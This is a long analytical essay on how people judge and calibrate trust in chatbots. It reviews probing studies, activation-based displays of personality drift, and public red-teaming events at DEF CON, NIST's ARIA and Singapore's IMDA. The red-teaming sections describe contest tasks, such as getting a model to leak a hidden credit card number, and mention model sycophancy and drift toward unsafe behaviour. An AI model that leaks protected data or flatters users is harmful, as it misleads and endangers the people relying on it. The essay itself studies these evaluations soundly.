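Finding a fault can also be a reason to trust a model more. Someone who expects half of a chatbot's replies to be biased, and finds one biased reply in ten, should trust it more than before. Many participants in the probing study did not find the problems they expected, so some may have been too sceptical at first, and the session may have made their opinion more accurate.

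The earlier survey gives a rough idea of how sceptical people are initially. Its respondents rated how likely chatbots were to produce various harmful outputs, from 1 ("very unlikely") to 5 ("very likely"). The median was 1.5 for offensive language, 2 for discrimination, and 3 for misinformation and unhelpful replies. If participants in the probing study held similar views, most already thought discrimination unlikely, so a rise in trust on that point would have corrected little excessive doubt. They would have had more room to become less worried about misinformation.

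Whether the participants' final ratings were too high depends on how often the chatbot failed on the kinds of question they cared about. A general rating is also hard to compare with a failure rate, because nobody has established what failure rate warrants a four out of five. The study shows that trust can rise after probing, even among people who found a problem, but further evidence is needed to show that the increase was unearned.

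### Would ordinary use have done the same?

Everyone in the study was asked to look for problems. Half an hour of discussing recipes and holiday plans with the same chatbot might have raised their trust just as much.

The earlier survey found that people who use chatbots more also trust them more. Tolsdorf and colleagues statistically sorted its respondents into three groups by their pattern of answers. The 44 "Confident Adopters" saw the least risk and gave high ratings for trust and fairness, and 75% of them used chatbots more than once a week. The 37 "Hesitant Skeptics" had the least trust and saw the most risk, and 41% of them used chatbots that often. The remaining 42 respondents fell between the two in their view of risk. Use may build trust, or people who already trust chatbots may choose to use them more, but the frequent users among the sceptics show that regular use doesn't lead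 everyone to trust chatbots.

Ordinary conversations can produce the kind of trust that Tolsdorf and colleagues describe. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), people used a chatbot that compares political parties for voters. Most interviewees knew something about the limitations of such chatbots, but few questioned this one's answers. One had never used a language model and disliked AI, yet trusted the chatbot because it seemed competent.

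Experience can also teach people when to be careful. The 192 participants in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) typically accepted answers to everyday questions without checking, but often verified answers that mattered to their work or personal lives. The study describes people adjusting their trust as they learn to judge whether an answer is plausible. Ordinary use may therefore raise trust at first and make it more selective later, and a single probing session would capture only the initial rise.

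Part of the rise among sceptics may also be a statistical effect, regression to the mean. Answers to a questionnaire vary a little from one occasion to the next, so people who give unusually low ratings the first time will, on average, give higher ones the second time, even if nothing happened in between. This can't explain why the average for all participants went up.

An experiment could separate these explanations by randomly assigning people to three groups. One would probe the chatbot for problems, another would use it for everyday tasks for the same length of time, and the third would do something unrelated. All three would rate the chatbot's trustworthiness before and after. Any change in the third group would have to come from something other than using the chatbot, such as answering the questionnaire twice. Comparing the changes in the first two groups would show how looking for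 problems affects trust beyond the effect of ordinary use.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) shows how to set up part of this comparison. Its participants completed surveys before and after talking to an AI agent. The survey questions included whether they would be comfortable acting on an AI assistant's advice without double-checking it. Everyone talked to the same agent, but a randomly chosen group also received notes that pointed out manipulative tactics in its replies, starting after the third turn. Because both groups talked to the agent, the researchers could separate the effect of the notes from the effect of the conversation. A probing study could do the same by replacing the notes with an instruction to look for faults.

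Comparing the three groups would show what causes the rise in trust, but not whether the model has earned it. To test that, each group that talks to a chatbot should be split in half. One half should get a chatbot with a low failure rate and the other half one that fails far more often, with both rates measured in advance on the kinds of questions people ask. If trust rises by the same amount for both chatbots, people are responding to something other than reliability, but if it rises for the better one and falls for the worse one, they are learning from what they see. The experiment would also need to test more than one format, because trust fell after some workshops.

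Another variation could test whether people trust a chatbot more because they read its replies as deliberate. Some probers would see five separately generated replies to each prompt, and others would see only one. With five replies, Nadia would have known from the start that the chatbot's advice to Emma varied by £1,500. If those who see five replies gain less trust in an equally reliable chatbot, that would directly support the explanation Tolsdorf and colleagues propose.

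## The view that conversation alone does not show how a model will behave

Tolsdorf and colleagues worry about the conclusions people draw from a probing session. Other researchers doubt that a conversation provides enough evidence to draw the right ones. Someone who talks to a chatbot sees only the text it produces and has to guess how it will respond to anything they haven't asked. They base these guesses on long experience of other people.

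Conversation is a less reliable guide to a language model's behaviour than to a person's. A colleague who can explain how a mortgage works can almost certainly add up a bill, and one who has been kind all morning is unlikely to turn cold when someone mentions a pension. A language model may explain the mortgage but fail to add up the bill, and its manner may change with the topic. Researchers who hold this view therefore want to give users something besides the conversation, such as a display of the model's internal state.

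### From one answer to the next

When people see a model answer one question, they form beliefs about how it will answer others. Vafa and colleagues call this the human generalization function and write it as b(x | x′, f), the probability a person assigns to model f answering question x correctly after seeing its answer to a different question, x′.

People revise their beliefs about a model in ways regular enough to predict. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to identify pairs of questions where seeing the answer to the first would change someone's belief about how the model would answer the second. It scored an AUROC of 0.81, against 0.60 for a method that knew only whether the first answer was right. By BERT's estimates, the average chance that someone would revise their belief was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. If a model answers a basic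 question about colour correctly, people probably won't change their minds about how well it knows chemistry, but they are more likely to if it gets the colour question wrong.

That is a sensible way to judge a student, but it can fail with a language model. Llama-2 (70B), one of the models in the study, worked out which position a footballer held after players swapped places. Respondents then expected it to solve an almost identical problem, and it didn't. It also answered a question about Hume's moral philosophy, then failed one about whether it is clearly wrong to stab someone, or for a father to take away his son's games.

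Such gaps can make a more capable model worse to use. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that can both do any arithmetic. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. A user correctly concludes that the first model is good only for arithmetic. After seeing the second do multivariable calculus, the same user gives it all three kinds of question, including the single-variable calculus it can't do.

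Suppose there are ten questions of each kind. The first model answers 10 questions and gets them all right, while the second answers 30 and gets 20 right. The second solves more problems but makes ten errors, so whether it is worse depends on how much harm an error does. If an error does as much harm as a correct answer does good, the two models tie. If errors do more harm than that, the user is better off with the first model.

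To look for this effect in real models, the researchers scored eight models on how well people's expectations matched the models' performance. The score rewards confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones, and wrong answers count for more when a user requires more confidence before relying on the model. GPT-4 scored best (0.569) for a user who required more than 50% confidence, but worst (0.379) for one who required 99%. Alpaca, a far weaker model, scored best at that level (0.392).

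The reversal is less dramatic than it sounds. At the 99% level, nearly all of the score comes from questions the model got wrong. The two figures imply that people would have given each model slightly more than a 60% chance of answering its own missed questions correctly, with a difference of only a point or two. These beliefs were also BERT's estimates for 500 random pairs of questions. It is safer to conclude that people would have trusted GPT-4 about as much as a much weaker model on the questions each got wrong.

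The survey's respondents saw one answer from an unnamed model, whereas a person who probes a chatbot sees dozens from the same model. Also, GPT-4 dates from 2023, and Vafa and colleagues expected people to generalise differently as they learned more about language models.

More recent studies compare how people and models generalise. In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) used a game in which players infer a hidden concept from numbers that fit it. A player shown 38, 41 and 43, for instance, might infer "numbers around 40". People switched easily between this kind of similarity and mathematical rules, and could generalise from a single example. Models relied more on rules and needed more examples. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) found a similar contrast in grammar. People who met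 a new verb in active sentences could use it in the passive without knowing what it meant, while language models generalised quite differently.

Both studies suggest that people mispredict a model's answers because they assume it generalises as they do, though neither study asked anyone to make such predictions. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that researchers who use language models to simulate people can make the same mistake, expecting human-like performance on related tasks after seeing human-like answers to one.

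### A display of the model's internal state

A change in how a chatbot treats its user may be harder to notice than a wrong answer. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn argue in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) that a model can drift towards unsafe behaviour over a conversation while its tone stays the same. They built a display to show this drift and tested it on 246 people in the United States.

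Each participant talked to two chatbots for ten minutes each. Both ran on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model whose internal activity researchers can inspect. One had instructions to act as an assistant, and the other to be a bold, opinionated character who would play any role. Before each chat, participants read the chatbot's instructions and predicted how strongly it would show six traits: empathy, toxicity, romanticness, sycophancy, sophistication and roboticness. They rated each trait from −10 to +10, with opposites such as "sycophantic" and "honest" at the two ends, and rated all six again after the chat.

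Participants had no display in the first session. For the second, the researchers randomly divided them into three groups. The control group of 81 saw only a list of the traits and their definitions. Another 85 people saw a static chart of trait scores, computed from the chatbot's instructions before the conversation began. The remaining 80 saw a chart that changed after every message, a panel that traced one trait from turn to turn, and a notice showing which trait had just changed most.

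The scores come from the model's internal state, which is a long list of numbers that changes as the model processes text. For empathy, the researchers had the model answer 40 questions under instructions to be compassionate, and the same questions under instructions to be detached. They averaged the internal states for each set of answers and subtracted one average from the other. The result, *v*, is the direction in which the state moves as the model becomes more empathetic. During a chat, they recorded *a*, the state when the model had read the user's message but had not yet started its reply. The score is:

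s = (a·v) / ‖v‖²

The top line multiplies each number in *a* by the matching number in *v* and adds the results, so it is large when the two lists point the same way. Dividing by the squared length of *v* expresses this as a multiple of *v*'s length. For example, if *v* = (2, 0) and *a* = (1, 3), then a·v is 2, ‖v‖² is 4, and the score is 0.5, which means that the state lies half of *v*'s length in the empathetic direction. The 3 has no effect because it is at right angles to *v*. A negative score means that the state points towards detachment. The researchers then rescaled the scores for every trait to run from −1 to 1.

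The researchers measured each person's error by squaring the gap between rating and score for each trait, averaging the six squares and taking the square root. In the first session, errors averaged about 0.6 to 0.7, equivalent to six or seven points on the participants' scale of −10 to +10.

Errors were larger after the chat than before it, rising from 0.57 to 0.64 for the assistant and from 0.63 to 0.69 for the role-player. But the first figure in each pair compares predictions with scores based on the instructions alone, while the second compares ratings with the average score over the conversation, which may be harder to match. Errors also rose when the researchers compared both the predictions and the later ratings with the instruction-only scores, but the chatbot's behaviour had changed by then, so those scores no longer described it. The study shows that people still made large errors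 after chatting, but it is weaker evidence that chatting made their judgement worse.

In the second session, people with either display had smaller errors than the control group. The effect size, which is the difference between the group averages divided by the typical spread among individuals, was d = −0.36, so the average person with a display did better than about 64% of people without one. The updating display led to smaller errors than the static one (d = −0.32) when the researchers compared ratings with the average score over the whole conversation, but it had no significant advantage when they used the starting or final scores. The displays helped mostly with the role-playing chatbot.

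Karny and colleagues also report an average error of 0.33 across the two display groups, which would mean the displays roughly halved the usual error. That is hard to reconcile with an effect of d = −0.36, or with their choice of a participant with an error of 0.53 as an example of someone who did well. The modest effect size is therefore safer to rely on than the 0.33 average.

The control group became more confident without becoming more accurate. On a seven-point scale, their confidence that they could predict the chatbot rose by 0.41 over the study, and their trust in it rose by 0.27. People with a display showed no significant rise in confidence. The researchers conclude that the displays limited overconfidence, although a significant rise in one group and not in the other doesn't prove that the groups differ. The control group's rise in trust is also relevant to whether ordinary use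 raises trust as much as probing does, because these people had been told only to watch how the chatbot's personality changed, not to look for faults.

### When the reader and the score disagree

One participant with the updating display, P224, asked the role-playing chatbot how to make friends and how to start narrating audiobooks. P224 decided to ignore the display and judge the chatbot by its replies, found it "very kind and empathetic", and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy. The model's empathy score was negative on every turn and averaged −0.38, so the study counted this as the largest possible miss on that trait.

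Karny and colleagues acknowledge that the replies read as supportive, but they treat P224 as having missed something the display could have shown. P224 may instead have judged the replies correctly, and the score may have been wrong. Someone who asks whether a chatbot is kind usually wants to know how it writes to people, and the replies were better evidence of that than the score.

The researchers checked their scores by having Claude, another language model, write sets of chatbot instructions that called for each trait at ten strengths. The scores rose almost in a straight line with the requested strength, with an R² of at least 0.90 for all six traits, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Three people then rated 60 of the sets without knowing the requested strength, and on average their ratings were within about one point in ten of it.

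Both checks concern instructions written to express a trait. They show that the score changes with those instructions, but not that a chatbot with a low empathy score writes cold replies to a person asking about friendship. In a further check, the researchers simulated conversations with messages designed to bring out each trait. Messages meant to elicit empathy raised the assistant's empathy score by 0.66, but those meant to elicit sycophancy raised its sycophancy score by only 0.06. Either this chatbot is hard to make sycophantic, or the score is poor at detecting sycophancy.

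Another participant's experience supports the score. P146 had the static display, which showed the assistant as very slightly empathetic. When P146 changed the subject to personal finance, the hidden empathy score fell to −0.65, and it averaged −0.51 over the next nine turns. P146 found the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring" and rated its empathy at −0.7, so the score had picked up something a reader could also see. But P146 noticed the change from the conversation alone, despite a display that suggested otherwise, which is some evidence against the view that conversation isn't enough.

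The case for looking inside a model is stronger for sycophancy than for kindness. If a chatbot agrees with someone's business plan, the reply may look the same whether the plan is good or the chatbot is flattering them. Karny and colleagues make this argument for using internal scores instead of having a program rate the text. But a person can also test for flattery in conversation by presenting the same plan as their own in one chat and as a rival's in another, then comparing the replies.

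Another difficulty is that the displays showed participants the same kind of scores that the researchers used to mark their answers. Karny and colleagues reply that people had to judge the whole conversation, so they couldn't just copy a number. That is a fair defence of the static display, which showed only the starting scores, but it is less convincing for the updating one, which let people look back at every earlier turn. P229, one of the most accurate participants, described watching the chart swing and comparing the percentages, and rated empathy at −0.4 when the average score was −0.46. P229 had clearly learned to read the chart, but may not have become any better at predicting what the chatbot would say.

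A better test would have people predict the chatbot's replies. After their chat, participants could read a new message from a distressed user and choose which of two replies the chatbot would give. If those who had used the display chose correctly more often than those who had not, they would have learned something from the internal score about the chatbot's behaviour that they had missed in the text.

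### Optimism about one's own chatbot

In the earlier *Neural Transparency* study, Karny and colleagues had 80 people predict the traits of an emotional-support chatbot from instructions they had written themselves. Participants misjudged 11 of the 15 traits the researchers could analyse. They expected more empathy, encouragement and honesty, and less sycophancy, than the internal scores indicated. This is a plausible mistake, since a person who writes "be supportive" is thinking of comfort and may not consider that the chatbot could also endorse a bad idea.

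Their predictions still correlated positively with the scores for all 15 traits, at 0.68 for empathy. People could tell fairly well which instructions would produce a more empathetic chatbot, even though they overestimated how empathetic it would be.

That overestimate depends on what counts as a high level of empathy. The researchers set the top of each scale by having a language model write instructions that expressed the trait as strongly as possible. A participant who chose eight out of ten may have meant only "about as warm as a good friend". Karny and colleagues also note that the coarse rating scale may have made predictions look more extreme than people intended. The scores themselves were less dependable than in the later study, with R² values ranging from 0.90 down to 0.34, the value for hallucination (the tendency to make things up).

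Half of the participants saw a chart of these scores before chatting. They rated its helpfulness at almost six out of seven, but they revised their instructions no more often than the others and felt no better able to predict unintended behaviour. They ended with more trust in their chatbots, at 5.60 against 5.13 out of seven. However, the change in trust during the session did not differ significantly between the groups, so the chart may not have caused their higher trust.

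### Asking the model to explain itself

A model can also give people extra information by explaining its answers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 volunteers predict GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions. Each volunteer saw one question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to a related question. In a second phase, the volunteers also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer. The researchers scored the predictions against GPT-4's actual answers, so the dispute over internal scores does not apply to this study.

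People's accuracy barely rose, from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose sharply, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. The gain in accuracy is about 14 more correct predictions in 700, which could easily be due to chance. Some of the added confidence may have come from people seeing the explanations second, when they already knew the task.

| How the second question differed from the first | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
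|---|---|---|
| A word such as "all" became "some" | 82% | 84% |
| It included extra facts | 76% | 82% |
| A key term became a near-synonym or a broader term | 76% | 80% |
| GPT-4 wrote a new variant | 46% | 47% |
| It reversed an assumption | 36% | 40% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. People did well when the second question stayed close to the first, often by assuming that GPT-4 would give the same answer again. When the new question reversed an assumption, for example by asking what would happen if a country had a president instead of a king, they were right only 36% of the time. With 100 predictions of this kind in each phase, that is too low to be bad luck, and it suggests that people usually had the wrong idea of what GPT-4 would do.

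The volunteers' notes show that explanations sometimes helped and sometimes misled them. One volunteer read that programmes provide free or cheap school lunches to eligible pupils, and used this to predict GPT-4's answer about whether pupils are guaranteed lunch. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers' work with more dangerous jobs, a volunteer concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one. Hong and Roth don't claim that the explanations describe how GPT-4 reached its answers. An explanation can help only if it gives a rule that the model also applies to the next question.

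### Algorithms that people predict well

People can sometimes predict a complicated system very accurately from its behaviour alone. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) argue in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* that this happens when the system's rule meets three conditions. The rule must be available, meaning that it comes readily to mind; compact, meaning that a person can hold it as a single idea; and aligned, meaning that the system applies it as the person would. They claim that these conditions together are enough for accurate prediction, and that prediction fails if any one is missing.

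They tested this on 1,250 people and 25 algorithms that rank social media posts. Each participant saw political posts ranked by one algorithm, with no description of its rule. After some practice with feedback, participants predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher.

Five of the algorithms met all three conditions. Some were simple, such as ranking by number of likes, and others were complex, such as ranking by how factual a language model rated each post. The other 20 failed at least one condition. Ranking by the share of commas in a post's punctuation is simple, but few people would think of it. Another algorithm favoured good or bad writing depending on how many likes a post had, which is hard to think of as a single idea. A third ranked posts by likes after the researchers added random noise to the counts.

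Participants were right 85% of the time for the five algorithms that met all three conditions, and 54% of the time for the other 20, barely better than guessing. Accuracy was at least 79.6% for each of the five and at most 61.6% for each of the others. The complexity of the computation mattered little; for example, people could predict rankings by a large language model but not rankings by a count of commas.

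About 8% of participants got at least 80% of their predictions right even though their description of the rule had little or nothing to do with the real one. For example, someone who thinks a feed rewards shares will still predict well if it actually rewards likes, because popular posts tend to have plenty of both. Those predictions will stay accurate only while posts with many shares also tend to have many likes.

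The theory is partly true by definition. If "aligned" means that the algorithm applies an idea as the person would, then anyone who finds the idea will predict correctly. Popowski and colleagues also decided themselves which algorithms met which conditions. But the definitions don't guarantee that people will find the idea, and participants usually found it for the five algorithms that qualified. They did so without seeing internal scores or explanations, so behaviour alone is sometimes enough to predict what an algorithm will do.

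### Do language models meet the conditions?

A feed algorithm does one job, but a chatbot will attempt almost any, so it may meet the conditions for some questions but not others. If someone asks a language model to pick out posts about politics, Popowski and colleagues expect people to predict its choices well, because "about politics" is a familiar idea that people and models apply in much the same way. The same reasoning does not extend to predicting whether the model is good at mathematics or will stay kind for an hour.

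Availability fails when a reply depends on something the user wouldn't think of. P146 had no reason to expect that a question about retirement savings would make an assistant colder. Users also don't normally suspect that a small change in wording could alter the answer.

Some evidence suggests that the behaviour of stronger models can be described more compactly. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred how likely a model thought something was and compared this with the model's choices. Weaker models' choices followed their inferred beliefs only loosely, while stronger models came closer to a simple rule of acting once the probability passed a threshold. For the most capable models, predictions remained accurate for wordings and subjects not used in the fitting. But these predictions came from a statistical method fitted to many responses, and a person chatting with the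 model may not notice the same regularity.

Alignment is the hardest condition to meet. The calculus example describes a model that breaks it, and the footballer problem is a real case. Better models will make fewer such mistakes, but the remaining ones may be no easier to foresee, and a little practice may not be enough. Everyone in the feed study had practice questions with feedback, but their accuracy still stayed close to guessing for most of the algorithms that broke a condition.

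Chance also makes behaviour hard to predict. People could predict a feed that ranked posts by likes, but when the researchers added noise to the counts, accuracy fell to just over 60%. A chatbot's replies also vary by chance. Nadia could probably predict that the chatbot will tell Emma to ask for somewhat more than her £34,000 offer, since most advisers would. She can't predict whether it will suggest less to Emma than to Jack on a given occasion, because two replies to Emma may differ by nearly as much as a reply to Emma and one to Jack. She couldn't rely on a display like the one Karny and colleagues built either, since a chatbot could score well on all six traits and still suggest lower salaries to women.

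## Whether reported problems measure the model or the people

Organisers of a probing exercise often announce how many problems the participants reported. That number reflects the participants as well as the model, so a large number does not necessarily mean the model is bad. It depends on which questions people asked, how often the model failed on them, how often people recognised a failure, how often they reported the failures they recognised, and how many sound replies they flagged by mistake.

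Suppose someone reads 1,000 replies from a model, 100 of them faulty. They recognise and report half the faulty replies and wrongly flag 5% of the sound ones, which makes 50 correct flags and 45 mistaken ones, 95 in all. They then put harder questions to the same model, and 300 of its 1,000 replies are faulty. At the same rates, they make 150 correct flags and 35 mistaken ones, 185 in all. The number of flags nearly doubles because the questions are harder, although the person and the model are the same.

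The count can also stay almost the same when the person or the model does change:

| Case | Faulty replies | Correct flags | Mistaken flags | Total flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reader, ordinary questions | 100 | 50 | 45 | 95 |
| Same reader and model, harder questions | 300 | 150 | 35 | 185 |
| A better reader | 100 | 86 | 9 | 95 |
| First reader, a worse model | 200 | 50 | 40 | 90 |

The better reader recognises 86% of the faults and wrongly flags 1% of the sound replies. The worse model makes twice as many faults, but they are harder to spot. The first reader recognises only a quarter of them, so ranking the two models by number of flags would favour the worse one.

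In symbols, the number of flags is

F = N[f·r·s + (1 − f)·a]

where N is the number of replies, f the share that are faulty, r the share of faults the person recognises, s the share of those they report, and a the share of sound replies they flag. The choice of questions has no letter of its own because it works through the others. Harder questions raise f, for instance, and unfamiliar subjects lower r.

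A researcher who knew the person's habits could work backwards to the model's failure rate:

f = (F/N − a) / (r·s − a)

For the 185 flags, this gives (0.185 − 0.05) / (0.5 − 0.05) = 0.3, which is correct. Organisers could measure how often the person flags good and bad replies by mixing in some they already know to be good or bad. This works only if the planted faults are about as hard to spot as the model's own.

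### A contest at a hacking conference

In August 2023, three organisations ran a red-teaming contest at the DEF CON hacking conference. Writing for the White House, Mislove (2023) described it in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* as the first public assessment of its kind. According to the organisers' press release, Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, 2,244 people tested models from eight companies. Most were conference-goers, and one organiser flew in 220 students.

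Participants had 50 minutes to attempt tasks from a board of 21, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. One task was to get a model to make an arithmetic mistake, and another was to make it reveal a hidden credit card number. Participants submitted a conversation when they believed they had succeeded, and seven judges decided whether they had. Accepted submissions earned points, and the top three scorers each won a graphics card worth $4,500.

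The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, show how much smaller the number of confirmed problems was than the number of messages. They count 164,208 messages, including the models' replies, in 17,469 conversations. From these, participants made 6,384 submissions, and the judges accepted 2,702, or 42%. (The slides give 45.39%, which would fit if the judges had graded only about 5,950 of them.)

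People also chose unevenly among the tasks. The credit card task drew 2,350 conversations, while the least popular task drew 191. That task was to show that a model answered similar questions differently for a majority and a minority group, which is close to what Nadia wanted to know about salary advice. With about twelve times as many attempts, the credit card task could produce more confirmed failures even if models failed in a much smaller share of them.

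ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* reports that the organisers mainly concluded that chatbots were hard to trick into breaking their own rules but easy to push into making inaccurate statements. Judges accepted 76% of the submissions for faulty maths, 61% for invented geography and 45% for false statements about the law.

These percentages are shares of submissions, not the models' failure rates, and people submitted only attempts they thought had succeeded. Most claims of faulty maths were right because sums are easy to check. The lower figure for law may partly reflect participants' mistakes, since few people can tell a real statute from an invented one. The models could therefore have been worse at law than at maths despite the lower figure.

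A year later, the organisers of a second challenge at DEF CON wanted more than single examples. AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* says that one bad reply can show testers where to look but isn't a proper evaluation. At the event, 495 people looked for undocumented flaws in OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. According to *To Err is AI* (2024), a panel from OLMo's own safety programme decided whether each report justified changing the model's documentation, and paid cash for those that did. Independent experts were available to mediate disputes. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) found the event less flashy and more procedural than the first.

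The change made each accepted report more informative, because participants had to demonstrate a flaw in the model rather than one bad reply. But the number of these reports also depends on how many flaws the developer had already documented. A developer could lower the count by documenting more flaws without changing the model, and those flaws would still affect users.

### One application, three kinds of tester

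In the autumn of 2024, the US standards agency NIST ran a pilot called ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI). Any adult living in the United States could join its online red-teaming exercise, and 457 people enrolled. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) says the organisers invited lawyers, ethicists and policymakers as well as engineers. Five organisations submitted seven applications, according to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*.

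The tasks were harmless stand-ins for more serious problems. Red teamers tried to make a television guide reveal plot twists, which stood for private or dangerous information. They also tried to make a meal planner ignore dietary needs and a travel planner state falsehoods confidently. An application also failed if it withheld information it should have given, so a developer couldn't pass by making it refuse everything.

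NIST also tested the applications in two other ways. It put a fixed list of prompts to each one, and it had people use them as ordinary customers would. Annotators, people who label conversations according to written questions, then judged whether the application had broken its rules. NIST (2025) published example scores for three applications, on a scale where 10 means the greatest risk:

| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Ordinary use |
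|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 3.00 | 3.87 | 3.42 |
| Television guide | 5.00 | 5.40 | 3.26 |
| Meal planner | 5.33 | 4.24 | 2.50 |

NIST warns against comparing one application with another, since each did a different task. Comparing scores within a row is safer, because the application and the annotators' question stay the same. The meal planner's failure score was more than twice as high with fixed prompts as in ordinary use, and higher than when people were trying to break it. There were only eight fixed prompts, so a different eight could change the score a lot. One of them asked for hamburgers and hot dogs suitable for someone with coeliac disease. Each of the three scores measures how the application handled one set of questions, so none is its true failure rate.

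NIST concluded that annotators' judgements and testers' impressions from all three kinds of test can indicate a system's wider characteristics. Kennedy and colleagues concluded that public red teaming can produce meaningful results and that other countries could copy it. The organisers did not present these conclusions as a verdict on the applications.

### Stereotypes in nine countries

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) ran its exercise in late 2024 with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that had also helped to organise the DEF CON contest and the ARIA red teaming. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes two rounds. Partner institutes in nine Asian countries chose 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology for the first round, which was held in person in Singapore. The second round took place online over 12 days,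 with 308 participants from seven countries.

Participants looked for cultural stereotypes in four models, whose names the organisers hid. They wrote in English and in a regional language, and were told to behave like ordinary users rather than attackers. In workshops beforehand, the experts had listed the biases that mattered most in each country, such as caste in India and physical appearance in South Korea. A successful example earned three points if it took one prompt, two if it took two and one if it took three, with bonuses for covering several kinds of bias. In the first round, IMDA-affiliated staff judged the English examples, and one annotator per country judged those in its own language.

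| Event | People | Submissions or flags | Accepted | Share accepted | Flags per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON 2023 | 2,244 | 6,384 | 2,702 | 42% | 2.8 |
| Singapore, in person | 54 | 2,209 | 1,335 | 60% | 41 |
| Singapore, online | 308 | 3,104 | 1,887 | 61% | 10 |

The two Singapore rounds had much the same task, and annotators accepted almost the same share of flags in each, but the experts made four times as many flags per person as the online participants. The experts may have been better at finding bias, but they had also travelled to Singapore to spend half a day on the task, while online participants could leave after trying two prompts. The difference reflects the participants and the format, not the models.

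IMDA drew three main conclusions from the first round and called them indicative. It said bias is not uncommon in everyday use and is easy to bring out with one prompt, since 86.1% of the accepted examples needed only one. It also suggested that safeguards may be weaker outside English, because 69.4% of the accepted examples were in regional languages.

The scoring weakens the evidence about single prompts. Participants earned three times as much for succeeding with one prompt as with three, so most would have tried to do it in one. The language figure is a share of successes, so we can't calculate a failure rate from it without knowing the number of attempts in each language. IMDA says that participants' command of the languages influenced the result. If they wrote twice as many prompts in Thai as in English, we should expect twice as many successes in Thai even if the safeguards were equally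 good.

The claim that bias is "not uncommon" has better support, at least if it means only that bias exists in many forms. A few dozen people who behaved like ordinary users collected over 1,300 examples that a second person accepted. This is enough to support that claim, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary user would encounter bias. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a later exercise on data leakage, with over 80 participants from 14 countries.

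### When raters disagree

At all these events, someone had to decide which flags were right. In Singapore, the share of flags that annotators accepted varied greatly between countries and languages. The first round had one annotator per regional language, so nobody can tell whether a low share came from a strict annotator, careless participants or a better-behaved model. IMDA called annotation the hardest part of the project and suggested having several annotators review each regional-language reply.

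When several people judge the same output, researchers often measure their agreement with a statistic called kappa. It removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each call 10% of replies harmful. If they chose at random, they would still agree on 82% of replies (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), mostly because both would call them harmless. If they actually agree on 91%, then κ = 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. At that level of agreement, raters who each call 100 out of 1,000 replies harmful have only 55 of those replies in common.

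*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) measured agreement on whether attacks had succeeded. Three reviewers and the attacker rated each conversation. With the ratings reduced to success or failure, kappa was 0.49 for all four people and 0.55 for the reviewers alone, which the paper called poor to fair agreement. Agreement was modestly higher without the attacker's rating, which suggests that people judge their own attacks somewhat differently from how outsiders do.

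Some disagreements between raters are errors. If two raters disagree about whether a model got a sum wrong, a calculator will show who is right. Other disagreements come from vague instructions. In one Singapore example, a participant asked where a man from Bihar, in India, might look for a partner, and flagged the model's reply because it suggested only cities in Bihar. IMDA thought the flag might be unfair, since many people there do look for a partner from their own region. A written rule on whether to count such replies would get most raters to agree.

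Clearer rules can change the totals substantially. Before calibration, in which annotators settle how to apply a question, ARIA's annotators found 185 cases where an application had broken its rules, 445 where it had not, and 111 they could not decide. After calibration, they found 49 violations and 218 non-violations, with no undecided cases. The share of violations among the decided cases fell from 29% to 18%. Part of the fall may come from a different mix of conversations, because the second set was much smaller.

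Raters may also disagree because they have different views of what counts as harm. This is more likely if they still disagree after reading the same rule and explaining their reasons, or if the disagreement follows group lines, as in the survey where people from historically harassed groups called more comments toxic. Having raters judge some replies twice, weeks apart, helps show whether the problem is inconsistency instead. If two raters each stick to opposite answers, more training may only teach one of them to give the answer the organisers want.

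A majority vote works well when raters disagree because some made errors, but badly when their views really differ, because four raters can outvote the only one who belongs to the group a reply insults. WeAudit's verification step has the same risk unless some of the verifiers share the writer's background. Organisers could instead publish the split, so that a developer would see, for example, that four of five raters found a reply harmless and that the fifth was the only one from the region it describes.

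### Failures that users never signal

Public events ask people to report problems, but in ordinary use most people who get a bad reply don't mention it, according to Potts and Sudhof's *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (2026). They analysed 100,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, drawn from the public WildChat collection. An AI annotator, Claude Opus 4.6, found some kind of failure in 63% of them. The user gave no sign of a problem in 79% of the failed conversations and made the problem clear in 12%. The other 9% were mixed.

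Potts and Sudhof sort these invisible failures into types. In a "confidence trap", the model states something false with complete confidence and the user accepts it. In a "silent mismatch", the model answers a slightly different question from the one the user meant, and neither of them mentions it. The most common type is the "walkaway", in which the conversation stops abruptly.

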